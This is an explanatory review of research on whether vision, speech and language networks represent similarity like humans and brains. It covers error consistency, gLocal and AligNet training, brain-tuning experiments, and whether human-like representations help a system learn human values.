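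According to Parthasarathy and colleagues, training larger networks on more data has significantly improved predictions of people's responses to individual pictures. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper, even though their own results suggest the opposite. They add that the networks not only make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining mistakes have become more like people's.

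This trend is compatible with the lack of progress on similarity because the two tests measure different things. Error consistency depends on which pictures are hard. A network and a person might both fail on the blurriest photographs and succeed on the rest, yet disagree about whether a dog is more like a cat or a truck. The odd-one-out task mostly uses clear photographs that both would recognise easily, and tests how they relate the objects in them. More training data can help a network recognise blurred photographs or unusual drawings without changing how it relates categories to one another.

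Networks and people still often make different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted images, found error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between them. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people agreed with one another more than with almost any network. The networks' performance also varied more across kinds of distortion than people's did, which suggests that networks and people depend on different visual features.

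Error consistency is also hard to interpret for very accurate networks. A network that makes no mistakes would agree with the person above on 80 pictures, exactly the number expected by chance, so its error consistency would be zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that the measure must approach zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A drop in a very accurate network's score could therefore mean that the network has become less human-like, or only that it makes too few mistakes to compare.

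In *More Accurate, Less Human*, ten people averaged 72% correct on a test that included recognising objects from silhouettes. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but whether it got an item right correlated at only 0.53 with the share of people who did. For Claude Opus 4.6, a multimodal language model, the correlation was 0.81. The most accurate system was not the most human-like, but a system can score highly and still have a human-like pattern of errors.

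Even a network's overall Brain-Score, which includes behaviour, may not predict how closely it matches people on a new visual task. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested whether 12 networks grouped pictures of textures into the 47 classes that people had given them, such as striped, bumpy or woven. The best grouping captured about half of the information in the human labels. Networks' performance on this task did not correlate significantly with their overall Brain-Scores (−0.13) or with their neural or behavioural scores. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

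Two networks can fail on nearly the same images while differing greatly in which images they treat as alike. The clearest evidence is the experiment, described earlier, in which Huang and colleagues moved a vision transformer's representations far from the originals. Measured by CKA, the final network was less similar to the original than an untrained network was. Yet on four sets of new images, including sketches and artistic renderings, its error consistency with the original was still about 0.8. This was generally higher than the error consistency between the original and copies that differed only in the random seed of the last stage of training. Adding random noise to the weights until accuracy fell by the same amount left CKA similarity above 0.98, so simple damage to the network doesn't explain the low CKA similarity.

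## Can human-like similarity be trained into a network, and does it help?

Networks with nearly the same outputs can have very different representations, so it should be possible to make a network's similarities more human-like without making it worse at its existing tasks. Harmonization, a related method, changes which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. Other researchers have trained networks directly on people's similarity judgments or on brain recordings.

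### Changing the broad layout without losing detail

The simplest method is to fit a linear probe to people's choices on THINGS and use the transformed representations for other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this in 2023 with several versions of CLIP. For the ViT-L/14 version, agreement with people rose by 13 percentage points. But a simple classifier trained on the transformed representations, with five labelled pictures per class, had an average accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 67.7% on the original ones.

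The damage occurs because the THINGS choices mostly reflect broad categories and cover only one photograph of each kind of object. Keeping a tabby distinct from a Siamese therefore doesn't help a probe predict the choices. The usual penalty, which pulls the probe's weights towards zero, shrinks any feature that doesn't help, and this leaves little information for a classifier that later has to tell such cats apart.

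A penalty that pulls towards the identity matrix avoids most of this, but Muttenthaler and colleagues still saw a trade-off between agreement with people and performance on other tasks. They therefore added a term that protects each picture's neighbourhood. For a picture i from ImageNet, a softmax over its cosine similarities to all the other pictures gives a set of shares p_ij that add up to 1. The largest shares go to its nearest neighbours. The same calculation after the transformation gives shares q_ij, and the local loss is

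L_local = −[1/(m² − m)] Σ p_ij log q_ij

where m is the number of pictures and the sum runs over all pairs. The loss is smallest when the transformation leaves the shares as they were. At a low temperature, nearly all of each picture's share belongs to its closest neighbours. Pulling neighbours apart then costs a lot, while rearranging distant groups costs little as long as they stay distant.

The full method, called gLocal (short for global-local), chooses the matrix W that minimises

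(1 − α) L_human + α L_local + λ‖W − γI‖²

where L_human is the usual loss on the odd-one-out choices and α sets the balance between the two aims. The table compares the results for CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Measure | Original | Naive fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS (%) | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
| Accuracy with five examples per class (%) | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection (%) | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

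The anomaly test treats pictures of one class as normal. A picture counts as more unusual the farther it is from the nearest normal examples. The score is the chance that a picture from another class counts as more unusual than a normal one.

gLocal gave up almost none of the agreement with people, and it improved the other tasks instead of harming them. It kept the same nearest neighbour for 76.3% of pictures, slightly more than the identity penalty alone had done. The ten directions along which the new representations varied most resembled those of the naive fit, while the remaining 758 resembled the original network. The transformation had thus taken its broad layout from people and kept its detail from CLIP.

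The gains were largest on tasks that depend on broad groups. In one test, the classifier learned to sort pictures into 13 broad groups of ImageNet categories, and its accuracy on categories missing from its training examples rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and for a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures it fell from 79.0% to 78.5%.

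Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the transformation to false answers, in which the odd one out was never the picture people had chosen. Performance either stayed the same or got substantially worse, so the benefit comes from the content of the human choices and not just from extra fitting.

gLocal did much less for networks trained only on ImageNet. They improved on the tests with broad groups but hardly at all on the others, and their anomaly detection didn't improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts that people use, in which case no linear transformation could supply them.

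In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) applied the naive fit to six other transformers. Agreement with people rose by 12 to 15 percentage points in the last layer. In five of the six networks, broad categories also became more convex, meaning that the shortest path between two members, stepping between near neighbours, passed through fewer non-members. This didn't hold consistently for versions further trained to classify ImageNet. The paper repeats the warning that fitting to similarity judgments alone can erase properties that other tasks need.

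### AligNet

A linear transformation can only stretch and mix features that a network already has. To change the features themselves, researchers have to retrain the network, and 1,854 photographs are too few for that. To get enough data, AligNet, a method that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, trains one network to imitate people's similarity judgments and then uses it to label millions of new triplets.

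The teacher, which imitates human judgments, is a large version of the image-text network SigLIP with a linear transformation fitted to THINGS. Nearly every THINGS triplet was answered only once, so the data don't show whether the choice was obvious or close. The researchers therefore used VICE, which represents each object's properties as bell curves, to estimate how people's answers would split on each triplet. They drew 50 samples from the curves, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the transformation to these averages, with the penalty that pulls it towards the identity matrix. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The fit had no local term, but it did as well as gLocal on other tasks.

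The researchers then chose new triplets. They ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs through the teacher and divided them into broad clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points. Each triplet contains two photographs from one cluster and one from another, so it usually includes a meaningfully related pair. Random triplets would nearly always show three unrelated things. The method doesn't need category labels.

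The teacher then labelled ten million triplets. Each label is soft, meaning it gives a probability for each of the three pairs instead of selecting one pair. Using more triplets did not further improve performance on other tasks.

Finally, the researchers trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. For each triplet, the loss is

Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p_k and q_k are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for pair k, θ is the list of the student's weights, and θ₀ is the same list before this training began. The second term has the same purpose as the penalties in gLocal, which is to stop the student from losing what it already knows.

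Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 already picks the right pair, but its loss is 0.20 because its probabilities are much too even. If it gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 instead, the loss falls to 0.02. Soft labels therefore train the student to match how close each choice is, as well as which pair is most likely.

The students were vision transformers pretrained in different ways, including ImageNet classifiers, DINO, DINOv2, SigLIP and the captioning network CapPa. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) reports that their further training costs several orders of magnitude less than training the networks from scratch.

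### What AligNet changed

The students improved most on the broad triplets of the Levels dataset, where some had started near chance. After training, they agreed with the majority of people on 65.7% to 68.6% of these triplets, while one person agreed with the majority of the others on 61.9%.

The networks can exceed the human figure because a majority answer is easier to match than one person's choice. Suppose 65% of people would pick one picture in every triplet and 35% would pick another, and five people answer each triplet. A network that always picks the more popular picture will match the majority of the five 76% of the time. One person compared with the majority of the other four, with ties broken at random, will match only 57% of the time, because that person sometimes picks the less popular picture and four answers identify the more popular one less reliably than five.

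On triplets from a single category, the students scored 58.9% to 62.9%, below the human figure of 65.9%. ViT-L, the classifier that had been worst at these distinctions, improved by almost half, but DINO stayed at 62.9%. On triplets at class boundaries, where most networks had already done well, CapPa rose from 70% to 93%.

The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. On broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The networks had no training on response times, and the soft labels probably made this prediction possible.

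AligNet also moved representations as one would expect from human categories. Photographs of the same kind of thing moved closer together, photographs from the same broad category did so to a lesser extent, and different broad categories moved apart. Networks trained on very different objectives became much more similar to one another. In a further experiment, people judged triplets on which an AligNet network and a comparison network without human alignment gave different answers. Every participant agreed more often with the AligNet network.

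To test whether this helps with ordinary tasks, the researchers used four networks to train classifiers on ten datasets, including birds, flowers, pets and scenes, with only one labelled picture per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset. In one of the largest gains, DINOv2's accuracy at identifying pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level.

All the networks also improved on two tests of robustness. In one, the test pictures come from different subgroups than the training pictures, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and has to recognise others. The other, ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that people recognise but networks tend to get wrong. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, comparable to the gains from methods designed for robustness.

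These before-and-after comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from the human judgments. The teacher was bigger than most of the students and had been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so an ImageNet classifier might improve by imitating it even without those judgments. gLocal gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't use a teacher network, but its average gains in classification were only one or two percentage points.

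Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers, also said in the Max Planck Society's statement that the trained networks were more interpretable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives this some support. Networks that matched people's broad similarity judgments more closely also had features that were easier for people to interpret, while agreement on fine visual similarity had no such relation. But the reported p-values imply that the study compared only six networks, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The study also used existing networks, so it doesn't show that increasing a network's agreement with people makes it easier to interpret.

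### Which judgments help which tasks

Networks trained on THINGS or AligNet mostly learn what kinds of thing belong together. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, instead used judgments about images with roughly the same content. Their dataset, NIGHTS, has about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images, each made up of a reference picture and two variations on it. The three images differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets for which six to ten people all agreed on which variation was more like the reference.

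The researchers fine-tuned several networks with the loss

max(0, 0.05 − g)

where g is how much closer the reference is to the variation people chose than to the other one, in cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.32, g is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet has no further effect on the network.

Fine-tuning on human similarity judgments improved results in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 16 of 20 on dividing a picture into its parts, and 27 of 36 on estimating depth. For the last two tasks, the fine-tuning also applied the judgments to the networks' representations of separate image patches. Every network became better at finding the same item of clothing in another photograph. The networks also became better at choosing example pictures to show an image-text model before it classified a new picture.

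But on standard classification of natural photographs, most networks got worse. Sundaram and colleagues suggest this is because birds of different species can look almost the same, so a network that has learned to put similar-looking pictures together may confuse them. Too much fine-tuning also reduced the benefit. Performance on the clothing task rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its starting point.

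They then repeated the training with equally large samples from other datasets. Triplets based on small distortions, such as blur, and triplets based on ImageNet labels had little effect on counting or finding clothing. Triplets from THINGS worsened performance on both tasks.

Two differences may reconcile this result with the success of gLocal and AligNet, which also relied on THINGS. Sundaram and colleagues used the THINGS choices without any term to preserve the network's original similarities, which is close to the naive fit that had damaged CLIP. The tasks also differed. Knowing that a dog is more like a cat than a truck helps to sort pictures into broad groups, but not to count the dogs. Whether human similarity helps therefore depends on which judgments are used and on the task.

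The timing of the training may also matter. Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used NIGHTS at the start of training instead of the end. They trained the image half of CLIP on the human judgments for 32 epochs, or passes through the data, and then trained the whole network on about 15 million captioned pictures. The network did better across 29 classification tests and two tests of matching pictures to text than one trained without the first stage, although its advantage on ImageNet took about 15 epochs of the second stage to appear. Training finished networks on the same judgments had made them worse at classifying natural photographs. The difference may arise because a network with most of its training ahead can recover any fine distinctions that the first stage neglects.

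### Can a very misaligned network learn quickly too?

Some networks match human similarity judgments more closely than others, even without being trained to do so. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths asked whether the networks that match more closely learn new categories from fewer examples. They began with a theory that treats learning as communication between a teacher and a student.

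The teacher can see a new object and the student can't. The teacher describes it by comparing it with objects they both know, as in "it is closer to the dog than to the ladder". Each comparison is one bit of information. If the two represent the known objects differently, some of the comparisons will be wrong from the student's point of view. Let ε be the share that are wrong. By a standard result in information theory, each comparison then carries only

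C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits, and the number of comparisons the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C.

| Share of comparisons that are wrong | Useful bits in each | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The table is symmetrical because a student who knows that 90% of the teacher's comparisons are wrong can reverse them all and be right 90% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which highly aligned and highly misaligned students learn quickly and those in between learn slowly.

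Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether human-like similarity helps, using 491 networks trained on ImageNet and more than 425,000 human similarity ratings. They measured how well each network learned the classes of CIFAR-100 from 1 to 80 examples per class. The five most human-like networks did best, followed by the five least human-like and then the five closest to average. The order was the same on sketches, on artistic renderings and on ImageNet-A, where average accuracy was 59.9% for the most human-like group, 30.9% for the least human-like and 10.3% for the middle group.

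The advantage of high alignment is fairly well supported, though it is small across all the networks. After adjustment for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between alignment and accuracy on ImageNet-A ranged from 0.20 to 0.28, depending on the measure of alignment.

The U-shape is less convincing as evidence for the theory. The theory predicts the low point for networks that disagree with half of people's comparisons, but the analysis measured each network's distance from the average network. These are the same only if the average network agrees with people half the time. The least aligned networks would benefit in the way the theory describes only if they reversed most human comparisons, but networks' similarities usually correlate at least weakly and positively with people's. The averages for the groups of five also aren't adjusted for ImageNet accuracy, so some other property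 of those few networks may explain the pattern.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning from few examples, but not necessary. They also point out that the theory assumes a task that people can do well. For problems such as protein folding or drug design, it would be better for a network to match the laws of the domain than people. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly warn, in discussing AligNet, that human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions that a technical system may be better off without.

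### Training speech models on brain recordings

Fine-tuning on brain data has improved speech models much more than vision networks, where the gains were small. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) fine-tuned Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, two 90-million-parameter networks that learn to fill in missing stretches of recorded speech. They trained on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories from a radio programme, using data from the three of eight participants who had each heard about 16 hours.

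People's brains differ in size and shape, so the researchers projected all the recordings onto a common map of the cortex and kept about 30,000 voxels in auditory and language areas. They then trained each network to predict the response at a given moment from the preceding ten seconds of sound. All three participants shared a single output layer, and the network had to predict each person's response to a clip in turn, which worked better than predicting the average response. Training adjusted only a set of added weights, equal to 0.6% of the network's total.

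Moussa and Toneva fitted a new regression for each person and tested it on a story left out of the training. The tuned networks predicted activity in the language areas up to 50% better than the originals. They also needed only about a fifth of the recordings to match the originals' best scores, even for the five people whose data was not used in the tuning. The tuned networks also did better on a different dataset, in which 16 people listened to another story. A network tuned on one person improved too, but it needed about twice as much data from a new listener as the network tuned on three.

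Moussa and Toneva describe their ceiling as a share of variance but divide correlations by it, which would inflate the absolute scores. This doesn't affect the comparison between the tuned and original networks at any one voxel, because both networks' scores are divided by the same ceiling.

The effect on other abilities is harder to interpret. The tuned networks became better at identifying phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) and types of sentence, and improved further with more brain data. The paper calls these tasks semantic, but recognising phonemes is weak evidence that a network understands meaning. More importantly, networks tuned to reproduce the representations of LLaMA 2, a text-based language model, did just as well on both tasks. Brain recordings can therefore give a speech network information it lacks, but for these tasks a text-based model supplied it equally well, and text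 is far cheaper to collect.

### Making language models worse at predicting the brain

If resemblance to the brain helps a network, removing that resemblance should hurt its performance. *The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* tests this in vision networks. It notes that earlier studies had mostly shown correlations between alignment and performance, which can't establish a cause.

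Merlin and Toneva (2026) ran such an experiment on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from the radio programme.

Each model continued to train on predicting words, to preserve its language ability. At the same time, an added output layer learned to predict the brain recordings from the model's representations, and the researchers reversed the training signal that passed from this layer back into the model. The layer therefore learned to predict brain activity as well as it could, while the model changed to make those predictions worse. The researchers scored the predictions by the squared correlation between predicted and actual activity. Without the squaring, the model could have produced strong negative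 correlations while its representations still contained the information about the brain.

This procedure could harm a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva trained a control version the same way but with the brain images in shuffled order. They compared the two versions only for participants for whom the unshuffled version predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control and the two predicted words about equally well. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, six of the eight participants met both conditions.

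They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, meaning, morphology (the structure of words), reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on the model's representations and counted a win only if one version was significantly better than the other.

Overall, the versions that predicted the brain badly won significantly less often than the controls. They did worse in all five areas, especially in meaning and syntax, but none of these five differences was statistically significant when averaged over models and datasets. With *Harry Potter*, BERT's difference was significant in every area, while GPT-2's overall difference just missed significance. GPT-2's results were inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match with the brain. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general loss than for a loss in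 any particular ability.

The researchers also trained versions of the models to predict brain activity better. These versions beat the controls in every combination of model and dataset, and beat the unmodified models in most.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need alignment with the brain to keep their linguistic competence. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that much of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tasks. That would be expected if brain scores largely reflect word meaning, because a model that has lost information about meaning will do worse on tests of meaning whether or not brains use the same information. The control version can't rule out this explanation, because the shuffled images gave it nothing real to remove. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of language information that doesn't predict brain activity.

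### Does shared similarity help a system learn human values?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that representing the world in the same way is a precursor to expressing common values. They imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. The two know the same materials but would struggle to explain their aims to each other or to draw the same lesson from an experiment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also suggest using similarity judgments to measure how far people and machines agree about abstract matters such as morality.

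With Andrea Wynn, they tested part of this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Artificial agents repeatedly chose between actions described in words, and each reward depended on how people had judged the chosen action. The experiments covered ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. The researchers also collected similarity judgments about the actions from people and from several language models. Agents whose similarities were more human-like chose fewer bad actions while learning and generalised better to actions they had not tried.

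As with dogs and wolves, if an agent represents cheating at cards as similar to cheating in an exam, one bad result is enough to steer it away from both. An agent that groups actions by the objects involved might have to try every form of cheating separately. This matters for safety because some mistakes are too harmful to make even once.

But in these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. They rewarded agents for actions that people approved of, and tested how quickly and safely the agents learned which actions those were. An agent rewarded for actions that people condemn could use the same human-like similarities to find those actions faster.

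Suppose two systems represent three actions by the same pairs of numbers: (4, 3) for returning a lost wallet, (3, 4) for giving to charity and (−4, −3) for stealing. In both systems, the cosine similarity is 0.96 between the first two actions and −1 between returning the wallet and stealing. One system scores each action by adding its two numbers, which gives 7, 7 and −7. The other reverses the sign of that sum, which gives −7, −7 and 7. The first system ranks the two kind actions above stealing and the second ranks them below it, but no test of similarity could distinguish the systems because their representations are identical.

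Merlin and Toneva mention a proposal that brain-aligned language models may be safer and more trustworthy, but their tests measured linguistic competence. AligNet's gains on unfamiliar pictures are closer to a safety benefit, since a system that recognises what it sees is less likely to cause harm by accident. However, this added reliability would also make a system with a bad goal better at pursuing it.
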